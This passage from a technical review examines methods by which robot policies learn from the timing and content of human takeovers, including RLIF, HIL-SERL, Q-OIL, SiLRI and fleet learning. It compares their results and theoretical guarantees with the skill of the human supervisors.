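The penalty applies to a single action, but the value function also lowers the value of the earlier actions that led to it. If γ is 0.99, an action that makes a penalty of −1 certain 20 steps later has a value of about −0.82. A learner that copied a safety driver's last-moment braking would also brake late. One trained to avoid takeovers learns that approaching an obstacle fast has a low value, so it slows down early, even though the driver never demonstrated this.

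The supervisor's actions never receive the penalty directly, because nobody takes over from the supervisor. A bad correction can still receive a low value if it puts the learner in a position that soon leads to another takeover.

### Results with weak supervisors

Luo and colleagues tested the method on the same pen, walking and hopping tasks on which HG-DAgger's learners mostly fell short of their supervisors. The table shows the scores with the weakest supervisor in each task. A score of 100 again matches a reference expert.

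| Task | Supervisor | RLIF, well-timed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

In the hopping task, a supervisor performing at 15% of the expert's level produced a learner performing at 108%. When takeovers were well timed, the supervisor's own skill at the task hardly mattered in walking and hopping, where every learner scored between 100 and 109. It mattered more in the pen task, where scores ranged from 64 to 88.

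The method also worked on a real robot arm with a person supervising through a 3D mouse. Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, the arm took about 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of clearance, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. Luo and colleagues give no success rate for the operator working alone, so these results don't show that the robot surpassed its supervisor.

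### Where the skill came from

In the simulations, a separate value function guided when the weak supervisors took over. If it rated the supervisor's action clearly higher than the learner's, the supervisor took over with a probability of about 95%, and otherwise with a probability of about 5%. So a supervisor that could barely hop could still have excellent judgment about hopping. Luo and colleagues chose this design to allow for people who judge better than they act, but few people are likely to have such a large gap between the two skills.

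In the walking task, Luo and colleagues also tried weaker judges, which they trained on data from weaker policies.

| Level of the judge | Strong supervisor | Middling supervisor | Weak supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 109 | 100 | 103 |
| 60 | 86 | 71 | 67 |
| 10 | 79 | 39 | 34 |

With the weak supervisor, the learner's score fell from 103 to 67 to 34 as the judge got worse. A score of 34 is still above the supervisor's 20, but below the 44 from plain cloning. This is the paper's best evidence that judging skill sets the learner's level. Judging skill isn't the only influence, because a strong supervisor with a very poor judge still produced a learner that scored 79, although that score varied widely between runs.

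Some of the skill came from the starting data. Training began with 50 recordings of expert behaviour for the pen and hopping tasks and 10 for walking. Luo and colleagues gave every step in them a score of 0, the same as behaviour that had not led to a takeover. In hopping, the learner reached 75 with a weak supervisor and random takeovers. The timing of those takeovers carried no information about the task, so most of that skill presumably came from the recordings.

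The comparison with HG-DAgger also changes both the learning method and the rule for taking over. HG-DAgger's supervisors took over whenever their action differed enough from the learner's, without the judge's help. When both methods used random takeovers, their average scores were nearly equal in the pen task (35 for RLIF and 38 for HG-DAgger) and in walking (67 for both). RLIF was clearly ahead only in hopping, by 91 to 51. Good timing therefore seems to account for much of the large gains, which reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain. The choice of algorithm also mattered. A different reinforcement learning method with the same well-timed takeovers averaged only 43, 38 and 27 on the three tasks.

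### What the theorem guarantees

Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on two policies. One is the supervisor's acting policy, and the other is a judging policy, which the supervisor uses to decide when to take over. Rearranged, it is

J(learner) ≥ the larger of J(acting) and J(judging) − δε / (1 − γ)

where the last term applies whichever policy is better. Here δ is how much worse than the preferred action the learner's action can be before the supervisor objects, and ε is how often the learner disagrees with the two policies, taking the higher of the two rates. The corresponding guarantee for DAgger contains only the acting policy.

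Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the maximum return is 100. Let the acting policy earn 20 and the judging policy 90, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The last term is then 5, so the learner would earn at least 85, while DAgger would be guaranteed only 15.

But the theorem doesn't apply to this example. It assumes that the supervisor's own behaviour would not provoke a takeover, so each of the supervisor's actions is at most δ worse than the judging policy's choice. By the performance difference lemma, the supervisor's total shortfall is at most δ / (1 − γ), or 10 points, so if the judging policy earns 90, the supervisor must earn at least 80. A supervisor who earns only 20 could meet the assumption only if δ were at least 0.7, and the learner's guarantee would then drop from 85 to 55. The theorem is therefore least useful for supervisors who judge much better than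 they act, and they are the ones who make the method attractive.

The experiments used a different takeover rule, under which the assumption holds automatically. The judge compared the learner's action with the supervisor's action rather than with the best action it knew. A supervisor can't do worse than its own action, so it would interrupt itself only at random. But the learner can then avoid takeovers by copying the supervisor.

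In the jammed gear example, suppose the judge correctly rates backing off above pushing harder, but the operator always pushes harder. If the learner pushes, the operator would do the same, so there is no takeover. If the learner backs off, the judge rates that above what the operator would do, so again there is no takeover. Both policies score 0, so the takeovers leave the learner free to back off but give it no reason to prefer doing so. This freedom probably contributed a good deal to the score of 108 in hopping, because the learner could keep the better behaviour it had learned from the expert recordings instead of copying the supervisor.

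The proof also contains a step that doesn't follow. To avoid takeovers, the learner's actions must not be much worse than the judging policy's, but they can be better by any amount. The proof turns this one-sided condition into a limit in both directions:

|J(judging) − J(learner)| ≤ δε / (1 − γ)

If this were true, the learner could never beat the judging policy by more than a small margin. But the theorem needs only the half of the claim that limits how much worse the learner can be, and that half follows directly from the performance difference lemma. So the theorem still holds, and it puts no upper limit on the learner's performance.

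### What happens when takeovers stop

In practice, takeovers can't improve a learner that no longer provokes them. Suppose one policy inserts a part in 8 seconds and another in 5, and the supervisor is content with both. Each gets a total score of 0, so reinforcement learning doesn't favor the faster one. The learner may happen to settle on a policy better than anything the supervisor could do or imagine, but the takeovers don't train it to do so.

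The signal also weakens as takeovers become rare. If a learner provokes a takeover in one episode out of 500, a session of 100 episodes has an 82% chance of containing none. By that stage, a supervisor who occasionally takes over by mistake may be producing more false penalties than real ones. The learner can also reduce takeovers by hiding a fault instead of fixing it.

A stricter supervisor can provide the signal for longer, but only while it can still tell better behaviour from worse. Too much strictness can also limit learning. In simulated driving, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a program took over, and found that an intermediate setting worked best. When the program took over most readily, it kept the learner out of varied situations it could have learned from, and when it took over least readily, it taught the learner hardly anything.

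So when an agent learns from the timing of takeovers, its skill is limited by how well the supervisor judges actions instead of how well the supervisor performs them. This limit is looser, because a supervisor can approve of a good action without being able to produce it. It is also less exact, because it depends on which of many acceptable policies the agent happens to find.

### Combining timing with corrections

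RLIF has no separate training term for copying the corrections. Four other methods combine the timing of takeovers with imitation, usually because this needs less data.

Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) assigns every action a cost and sets a threshold for what counts as good enough. Actions the supervisor tolerated should have costs below the threshold, and the learner's last few actions before a takeover should have costs above it. During a correction, the supervisor's action should have a lower cost than any alternative. The method can also work with emergency stops alone. The main difference from RLIF is that in EIL someone has to choose how many steps before a takeover count as bad, whereas in RLIF the learned value function determines this.

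In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) assign a value of +1 to the human's action during a takeover and −1 to the action the learner would have taken. The learner then spreads these values to the unlabelled steps through a value function that receives no other reward. Without this spreading, the learner's success rate in the driving simulator MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%.

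When Peng and colleagues gave the learner a reward of +1 whenever the human was in control, it misbehaved constantly, because that kept the human driving. A reward of −1 for the learner's rejected action can't fix this, because the action never takes place and nobody sees what it would have led to. Assigning values instead avoids the problem, since an action can be given a value without being carried out.

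Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to take over. They assume that a person compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

The function Φ converts a number into a probability, giving 50% at 0 and 84% at 1. The effort of taking over is c. In their example, a robot's hand moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. Suppose steering clear is worth 3, the robot's expected action is worth 1 and c is 1. Then the person takes over with probability 84%. If the jar is plastic, the robot's expected action might be worth 2.5, and the probability drops to 31%.

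The same formula shows how much the learner can infer when nobody takes over. If taking over is tiresome and c is 3, the person would intervene only 16% of the time even for the glass jar, so a lack of intervention would be weak evidence that the robot was doing well.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) predicts where the learner is heading over the next second and shows this path to the human. If the human takes over, the learner learns to prefer the human's action to its own, now and in the next few predicted situations. Four predicted steps worked best in driving. With fewer, the learner missed some of the danger ahead, and with more, it applied the correction in places where the human would have acted differently.

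The table compares what the methods infer and what they assume.

| Method | Inference from a takeover | Inference from no takeover | Assumption about the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | The last action was bad | The action deserves no penalty | Takes over mainly when the learner's action is worse |
| EIL | The last few steps were bad and the correction is right | The action was good enough | Takes over promptly and corrects well |
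| Proxy Value Propagation | The correction is good and the learner's choice is bad | No direct label, only values spread from other steps | Stays attentive and always shows desirable actions |
| MILE | The human's action was worth the effort of taking over | The likely gain was too small | Acts nearly optimally and predicts the robot accurately |
| Predictive Preference Learning | The correction is better now and for a few predicted steps | No new preference | Knows and performs the best correction |

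All the methods except RLIF assume that the corrections are good enough to imitate, so what they learn depends on how well the supervisor acts. Their results reflect this, as the learners did worse than their human supervisors on most measures. The Proxy Value Propagation learner completed 86% of its test drives, while the human completed 97%. Its average return was slightly higher (354 against 348), but it had more than twice as many crashes per drive. The Predictive Preference Learning learner succeeded in 76% of drives and the human in 95%. The small car that Spencer and colleagues trained steered about 18% more jerkily than its human driver and kept less distance from obstacles.

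These learners trained only briefly, so more practice might have narrowed the gap. The 76% came after 12 minutes, and Proxy Value Propagation reached 46% in the same comparison. But the theory in Cai and colleagues only bounds how far the learner can fall behind the human, with one term for unfamiliar situations and another for wrongly inferred preferences. It gives no reason to expect the learner to do better than the human.

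In two simulated robot tasks, MILE's learner matched the supervising program's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it. This is a little surprising, because Korkmaz and Bıyık use the learner's policy to model what the supervisor would do, so a perfect fit would reproduce the supervisor. The learner may have averaged out some of the supervisor's errors. The test also suited the method, since the simulated supervisor took over according to the same formula that MILE uses to model takeovers. With a person supervising a real robot arm, the learner reached 80% success at fitting a block through a hole after four rounds of three attempts each.

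Peng and colleagues also give a bound that separates the two skills quite neatly. Let κ be the share of steps on which the learner does something undesirable and the human fails to take over. Let h be the human's error rate while in control, and ψ the share of time the human is in control. The expected discounted number of undesirable actions during training is then at most

(κ + hψ) / (1 − γ)

With κ = 0.01, h = 0.02, ψ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1.6. As the learner improves and the human takes over less, ψ shrinks towards zero and the human's own errors stop contributing to the bound. That leaves κ, the rate of missed takeovers, which depends on the human's skill at judging. However, the bound covers the human and learner together, so it doesn't show how the learner would behave alone.

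### How people time their takeovers

Most of these methods assume that a person reacts to what the robot is doing now. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption with the eight people whose corrections were much worse than their timing. Each person supervised three tasks, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them corrections.

When people took over, the robot's action at that moment was about as good, relative to the best available action, as when they didn't. Takeovers differed in that the robot's progress had stalled or reversed beforehand.

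Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model in which the supervisor is likely to take over if

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < a threshold

The best fit had k = 9 and a threshold of −0.158, so the model responds more to a clear setback than to a mere pause. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of real takeovers, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. Neither model was precise, as only 17.5% of the progress model's predicted takeovers happened, compared with 11% for the action model and 8% for random guessing. People's timing therefore partly follows progress, but much of it remains unexplained.

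This is a difficulty for RLIF, which penalizes the last action before the takeover. That action may have been reasonable given a mistake several steps earlier. Reinforcement learning can learn that the earlier mistake led to the penalty, but only with enough examples. Also, if people respond to the last nine steps, the same action in the same situation will be penalized only some of the time, depending on what came before. A learner given only the current situation can't distinguish these cases.

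The corrections were only slightly better than the behaviour they replaced. Depending on the person, the human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases. In 83% of takeovers, the robot moved towards the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have.

By the end of training, the learners preferred different actions from the people in the same situations, and the learners' preferred actions had higher estimated values. Some of the difference was stylistic, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. Learners and people both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so the learners did not clearly outperform people at the task. The learners were also rewarded for success, so they did not learn from takeovers alone.

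Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people supervise six training methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn either task in the steps allowed, which were 8,000 for one and 12,000 for the other. Korkmaz and Bıyık had also found RLIF unreliable with little data. Luo and colleagues did get it to work with a human supervisor on a real robot arm, but their episodes lasted at most 50 steps, while one of Teegavarapu and colleagues' tasks took about 400. Shorter episodes make it easier to trace a penalty to its cause.

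The way researchers simulate a supervisor can also change which method looks best. When the simulated supervisor followed the progress model, the six methods ranked in the same order as with human supervisors. When it instead reacted to the quality of single actions, as in the RLIF simulations, the order changed in HG-DAgger's favor. This is one comparison of six methods, but it is a reason to be careful with the simulated results above.

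### Corrections as suggestions

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a method, Q-OIL, that treats a correction as a suggestion. The learner receives a reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for each step on which a person was in control. The bonus makes the learner more likely to try what the person did. If another approach leads to a higher task reward, the learner can switch to it.

A simple bonus would recreate the problem that Peng and colleagues found. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 and each corrected step earns a bonus of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a correction lasting 20 steps would be worth about 1.8, so getting stuck and waiting for help would pay better than finishing. Q-OIL avoids this by learning two value functions:

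Q_task(s, a) = task reward + γ × Q_task(next step)

Q_optimistic(s, a) = task reward + bonus + γ × Q_task(next step)

The learner chooses actions using the optimistic values. A corrected step gets its own bonus, but the next step's value comes from Q_task, which contains no bonuses, so the mistake that led to the takeover gains nothing from the bonuses that follow it. In simulation, the version with two value functions performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with one value function got worse as the bonus grew.

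The bonus also loses influence as takeovers become rarer, because corrected steps make up a smaller share of the data. However, Q-OIL includes a weak term for copying corrections, and its weight is constant throughout training, so the agent is still pulled somewhat towards the person's own way of doing the task.

In simulation, with four human supervisors, Q-OIL did better than the other five methods. On a real robot arm, it learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates there were 10% to 50% higher than those of the competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort, although one person supervised all the robot's training.

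Two harder tasks used a pair of robot arms and started from a large pretrained policy. Q-OIL was compared with a method that had the same task reward and copying term but no bonus, which isolates the effect of the bonus fairly well. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the other method, and poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70%, compared with 30%. It also needed fewer takeovers on the backpack task, 17 instead of 36. These figures come from 30 test attempts for the backpack and 10 for the beans, and apparently from one training run per method.

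In further simulations, Q-OIL performed worse as the supervisor's corrections got worse, but its performance dropped less than that of the other methods. The robot tests showed faster learning from imperfect corrections, but none measured how often the person would have succeeded alone, so they don't show whether the robot became better than its supervisor. The learner also received a reward for finishing the task, which could keep improving it after the takeovers stopped.

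## What changes when takeovers are combined with a reward for success?

A reward for finishing the task still separates good attempts from bad ones after the supervisor stops taking over. It also means the learner doesn't have to assume that a correction was right, because it can see whether the attempt then succeeded. Q-OIL's learner had such a reward alongside its bonus for corrected steps. Several other robot systems rely more heavily on the reward, and some of their robots now outperform people who do the same task by teleoperation.

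### How HIL-SERL uses a correction

The model case is HIL-SERL, the system Luo and colleagues used to teach a robot arm to press a memory card into a motherboard.

1. The operator's demonstrations go into one store, the demonstration buffer.
2. The robot practises, and every step goes into a second store, the practice buffer.
3. When the operator takes over, the corrections go into both buffers.
4. The success recogniser supplies the reward.
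5. Each training update draws half of its examples from each buffer.

HG-DAgger would train the policy to reproduce the corrections. HIL-SERL's objective contains no term for copying. Training instead moves the value of each recorded action towards

reward + γ × Q(next situation, the action the learner would take there)

and then shifts the policy towards actions with high values. If the operator fumbles a correction, the success arrives later and the fumble gets a lower value than a cleaner movement would. The learner is free to find the cleaner movement.

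Training still uses each human step more often, because the demonstration and practice buffers each supply half the examples. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the practice buffer holds 30,000, training uses a demonstration step about 15 times as often as a practice step.

The formula also assumes that the learner, not the supervisor, acts next. AggreVaTe could lead a learner into situations that only its supervisor could handle. HIL-SERL is less prone to this problem because its values are meant to reflect what the learner can do from each position, but takeovers can still distort those values. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because they make the value function too optimistic. If a person rescues the robot every time it drops the card, the value function may start to assign a high value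 to dropping the card.

Discounting makes the robot faster. The memory-card robot chose ten actions per second, with a discount factor of γ = 0.97. At the start of an attempt, a success after 8.3 seconds was therefore worth 0.97⁸³, or about 0.08, while a success after 4.8 seconds was worth about 0.23. This difference rewarded faster movement even if nobody had demonstrated it.

### The comparison with HG-DAgger

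Luo and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on ten of the same tasks. They gave it as many demonstrations and practice episodes as HIL-SERL had, and aimed for a similar number of takeovers per episode. Each finished policy then made 100 attempts without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger time | HIL-SERL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
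| Fit solid-state drive | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Press cable into clip | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Mount top panel of shelf | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit car dashboard, two arms | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass object between arms | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit timing belt, two arms | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
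| Average of all ten tasks | 54% | 100% | 10.2 s | 5.6 s |

The table omits two tasks, the shelf's side panels, where HG-DAgger reached 77% and 79%. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for the timing belt, which took six hours. With HIL-SERL, the takeovers became shorter and eventually stopped, while operators had to keep stepping in with HG-DAgger.

HIL-SERL used slightly more human data than HG-DAgger because it also needed labelled examples for its recogniser. Collecting them took about five minutes per task, which seems too little to explain the gap. The larger difference is that HIL-SERL learned from everything the robot did on its own, while HG-DAgger discarded that data.

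Luo and colleagues call their robot's speed superhuman, but they compare its times with those of imitation learners, not people. When explaining how much data the recogniser needs, they mention that a teleoperated attempt takes about 10 seconds. Based on that rough figure, the robot was probably faster than its operators on most tasks, but the paper's evidence for "superhuman" speed is much weaker than its evidence that the robot outperforms HG-DAgger.

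### What the takeovers contributed

Luo and colleagues tested whether the reward makes takeovers unnecessary. On three tasks, they removed the corrections and raised the number of demonstrations to 200.

| Human input | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
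| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Flipping is a single quick movement that a person can hardly correct midway, so it is unsurprising that the learner managed without corrections. On the dashboard task, however, ten times the usual number of demonstrations did not make up for a lack of corrections.

A learner that never completes the task can't learn from a reward given only at the end. Suppose fitting the dashboard takes five correct moves in a row, and an untrained policy gets each one right 20% of the time. It will succeed about once in 3,125 attempts. If the operator takes over for the first four moves, the policy needs to make only the last one and succeeds one time in five. Once it has learned that move, the operator can hand over control a move earlier.

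The supervisor's skill at the task still matters, because the supervisor has to be good enough to bring the robot somewhere it can earn a reward. Being slow or clumsy on the way there makes training take longer but need not limit the finished policy. The method would offer little to a supervisor who couldn't fit the dashboard at all, since neither the corrections nor the robot's own practice would produce a success to learn from.

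The same comparison included DAPG, a reinforcement learning method that constantly pulls the learner's actions towards the demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it reached 8% on the memory card, 18% on the dashboard and 72% on flipping. On the dashboard, where rewards were hardest to find, DAPG did better than HIL-SERL without corrections, but it did worse on the other two tasks. A pull towards human behaviour seems to help when the learner struggles to find rewards and to hinder it otherwise.

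### Copying people only where they are consistent

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, vary the strength of this pull by situation. Their method, SiLRI, uses the demonstrations and corrections to model the average human action in each situation and how much human actions vary around it. It keeps the learner close to the average where human actions vary little and lets it deviate further where they vary more. In one task, hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook, people picked up the knot in much the same way every time, but their movements varied a good deal where the task required precision.

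Each component of an action runs from −1 to 1, and the squared distance the learner may keep from the average human action is

6 × spread + 0.1

With a spread of 0.02 the allowance is 0.22, and with a spread of 0.2 it is 1.3. A weight λ enforces this. The learner tries to maximise

[Q(s, a) − λ × squared distance from the average human action] / (λ + 1)

and λ rises in situations where the learner exceeds its allowance and falls towards zero where it doesn't. At λ = 3, copying has three quarters of the weight. At λ = 0.3, it has less than a quarter. When the robot learned to open a cabinet, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and then settled at around 0.3, so the learner began mostly as an imitator and ended mostly as a reward seeker.

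The knot was the hardest test. All methods trained for about 65 minutes, and each finished policy then made 15 attempts per task. ConRFT, in the table below, is a reinforcement learning method that gives a fixed weight to imitating people.

| Method | Close bin | Push T-shaped block | Hang knot | Pick up spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93% | 53% | 53% | 87% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% | 27% | 0% | 47% |
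| ConRFT | 100% | 47% | 0% | 87% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 67% | 100% | 87% |

Training took 40 to 60 minutes for the bin, the block and the spoon. On the knot, HG-DAgger did quite well early in training, but its success rate fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated in its data. SiLRI reached a steady 100% after an hour.

HIL-SERL's zero shows that its perfect scores elsewhere don't carry over to every setup. Zhao and colleagues let objects move by up to 30 cm along each axis and let the robot rotate its gripper freely, whereas earlier experiments had kept movements under 10 cm. In a space that large, the robot rarely succeeded by chance. HIL-SERL might have learned the task with more time, but SiLRI learned it sooner by copying.

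Zhao and colleagues removed the ingredients one at a time on the bin task. Without the reward, performance dropped sharply. Without the copying term, the learner eventually performed about as well as the full method but took 13 minutes longer. With a constant copying weight of 0.5, it learned fast and then got worse as imperfect corrections accumulated. On this task, at least, copying sped up learning, and the reward determined the final level of performance.

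Another comparison on the block-pushing task used two operators, a skilled one who needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one who needed 125. Across the two resulting training runs, SiLRI held a success rate of about 74% in the last ten minutes. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, and the lower edge of its confidence band fell to 40%. This is what one would expect if the reward makes the learner depend less on how well the supervisor acts, though one run per operator is weak evidence.

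In two tasks, inserting a USB plug and closing the bin, the SiLRI robot also needed fewer steps than the operator averaged in the 20 successful demonstrations recorded before training. In the knot task, people still have the advantage of learning quickly, since an unskilled operator can usually manage it after a few minutes' practice.

SiLRI protects the learner from a supervisor's occasional mistakes much better than from consistent ones. Its name for human inconsistency, "uncertainty", tends to hide the fact that people can be consistently wrong. If an operator always pushes harder on a jammed gear, the spread of their actions is zero, so SiLRI would keep the learner close to pushing even if the reward favoured backing off.

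### Sorting actions into good and bad

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) say in *π*0.6* that correcting their robots' large mistakes through takeovers does not necessarily make the robots fast. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts correct inconsistently, and occasional takeovers cannot fix general slowness. The robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its training had already included tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot.

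Their method, RECAP, gives every step a reward of −1, apart from a large penalty for ending in failure. A value function then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, as a negative number. For any stretch of an attempt, the advantage is

A = −(steps taken) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the function predicts 200 more steps, the robot acts for 50, and the function then predicts 120 more. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = +30, meaning the robot is 30 steps ahead of the original prediction. RECAP labels actions with an advantage above a threshold "positive" and the rest "negative". The model trains on all of them with the label as an extra input, and the label is set to "positive" when the robot is deployed. The model can therefore learn from bad attempts without tending to repeat them.

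The exception is corrections, which RECAP always labels "positive", whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well. But Teegavarapu and colleagues studied supervisors whose corrections often made things worse. With supervisors like these, RECAP would label many bad examples "positive". In treating every correction as good, RECAP is closer to HG-DAgger than HIL-SERL is.

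RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. But the improvements are over earlier stages of the robot's own training, so they don't show how the robot compares with its operators.

### Ninety-six robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides the clearest comparison with supervisors. Two-armed robots learned five tasks in three stages. They first trained on human demonstrations. They then went through takeover training with HG-DAgger, in which operators corrected several robots in parallel and all the robots shared one policy per task. In the last stage, the robots learned from their own successes, with no new demonstrations or corrections.

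Each policy ran 60 times on each of two robots that were not used to collect the data. Six teleoperators each did the same tasks 20 times, with the same rules for success. The figures below are success rates in per cent. The last two columns are the human results, and "best" is the teleoperator who did best at that task.

| Task | Demonstrations | After takeover training | After learning from own successes | Six teleoperators | Best teleoperator |
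|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 36 | 98 | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Fold T-shirt | 65 | 86 | 98 | 83 | 100 |
| Charge phone | 16 | 60 | 98 | 72 | 95 |
| Assemble stool | 63 | 82 | 93 | 83 | 100 |
| Package phone | 2 | 79 | 98 | 75 | 95 |
| Average | 36.3 | 81.0 | 97.3 | 80.7 | 98.0 |

After takeover training, the robots succeeded in 486 of 600 attempts, nearly the same as the human teleoperators, who succeeded in 484 of 600. After the robots then learned from their own successes, they succeeded in 584 of 600, which is 16.7 percentage points above the human average.

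A learner that copies corrections is expected to end up near its supervisor's level, and on average this one did, although the robots were 12 points below the teleoperators at charging the phone and 8 points above them at arranging flowers. The training wasn't pure copying, because the researchers also filtered the corrections, which can make a learner better than its supervisor. They kept corrections only from successful episodes, cut the first moments after each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate, and skipped the examples that the policy fitted worst.

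More takeovers did not obviously help, though. Going from four robots to eight left the success rate for charging the phone unchanged at 59%, and going from eight to sixteen lowered the rate for assembling the stool from 80% to 63%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that people may not have been able to watch so many robots properly. In two tasks, training with takeovers on a single robot gave worse results than using no takeovers. After that training, the test robots assembled the stool in 2% of attempts, down from 63%, perhaps because the policy had adapted to one robot and one operator's habits.

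### Why copying one's own successes works

The last stage went much further, even though its procedure, called FERT, is also a form of copying.

1. The robots attempt the task alone, and an operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Successful attempts go into a pool that all the robots share.
3. After a failure, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end.
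4. It searches the pool for the ten stretches of successful attempts that look most similar, and adds a second on either side.
5. The policy trains on the whole pool, but more often on the stretches that the search has picked out.

The failures therefore determine what the robots practise, and the successes supply the actions.

The jammed gear example shows how this can raise performance. A robot that pushes harder in 70% of jams and backs off in the rest succeeds 41% of the time, but about two thirds of those successes come from backing off. If it copies its successes faithfully, it will back off in 66% of jams and succeed 66% of the time. A second round of copying raises its success rate to 83%, and a third raises it to 88%.

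An action is more common among successes than among all attempts whenever it makes success more likely. *Learning from Fleet Experience* turns this into a small theorem. If the successes come from the current policy,

average of ∇ log π(a | s) over successes = ∇J / (T × J)

The left side is the direction in which copying the successes pushes the policy. On the right, ∇J is the direction that raises the success rate J fastest, and T is the number of decisions per attempt. So a small step of copying is also a small step of reinforcement learning. The cap on copying still applies, but the learner now copies a demonstrator that is slightly better than itself and improves along with it.

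A robot that never backs off will still never discover backing off this way. The theorem also covers only a single small update on fresh data, while the real robots made thousands of updates on a pool that included older attempts, and this difference matters in practice. When 16 robots copied their successes evenly, without the search, the success rate at packaging phones fell from 79% to 64%, whereas with the search it rose to 87%.

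The amount of experience mattered too. Only phone packaging used all 96 robots, while the stool used 32 and the other tasks 16.

| Robots learning to package phones | Success rate after own-success training |
|---|---|
| 4 | 51% |
| 8 | 71% |
| 16 | 87% |
| 32 | 93% |
| 64 | 95% |
| 96 | 98% |

All of these runs started from the 79% that takeover training had achieved, so further training with small fleets made the policy worse. A company with four robots would have done better to stop after takeover training.

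Takeovers were still needed to build a policy that succeeded often enough to learn from its own attempts, much as they were in HIL-SERL. With demonstrations alone, the robots packaged a phone in 2 of 120 attempts. At that starting rate, the 9,834 attempts that the 96 robots made in a day of training would have produced about 160 successes, compared with nearly 7,800 at the rate they reached after takeover training.

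The study also tested two methods that kept using corrections alongside a success signal, starting from the same takeover-trained policies. A single round of RECAP averaged 85.8%, and RLT, in which a robot learns small adjustments to a fixed policy, averaged 85.0%. Both narrowly passed the teleoperators' average, with far less data than FERT. RLT had 30 to 100 episodes per task on one robot. RECAP had 458 new attempts at phone packaging, compared with FERT's 9,834. FERT's lead of 11 or 12 points may reflect the amount of practice more than any harm done by corrections.

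### How fair are the comparisons with people?

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim about how robots compare with people. Its robots started from teleoperated demonstrations and improved by reinforcement learning, mostly on batches of their own recorded attempts. The better of two imitation learners had an average success rate of 68% over eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and juicing oranges. Learning from the batches raised the average to 92%, and a short period of live practice raised it to 100% (1,000 of 1,000 attempts). A juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. The paper's wording on speed varies, but its more careful version is that the robots approach the pace of skilled teleoperators in general and match or beat it on several tasks.

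Teleoperation holds people back in all these studies. Lei and colleagues note that it delays what the operator sees and does, and encourages slow, cautious movements. In the earlier comparisons, people were several times faster with their bare hands or sensor gloves. A robot that is 1.8 times faster than a policy trained on teleoperation may therefore still be much slower than a person using their bare hands. Similarly, a 75% success rate at fitting a phone, a charger and a manual into a box would be poor for a person.

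This leaves little support for the claim that robots have become better than people at packaging phones. It matters much less for the claim that a learner can surpass its supervisor, because the supervisor taught through the same controls, so the corrections the robots learned from included the same delays and caution.

The comparison also depends on which person the robots are measured against. In the fleet study, human operators' success rates at packaging phones ranged from 25% to 95%. Without the weakest operator, the human average on that task would have been 85% instead of 75%. The best operator on each task averaged 98.0%, slightly above the robots' 97.3%, but that average combines different people's results and benefits from luck, since each person made only 20 attempts per task. No single operator came close to the robots across all tasks, and the strongest of the six succeeded in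 88 of 100 attempts.

The rules may also have lowered people's scores. In four of the five tasks, an attempt failed if nothing useful happened for a set time (8 seconds in three tasks and 25 in the stool task), so a person could fail by stopping to think. Where the human completion time comes from demonstrations, as in SiLRI's comparison, the operators were presumably trying to show the task clearly rather than finish it as fast as they could.

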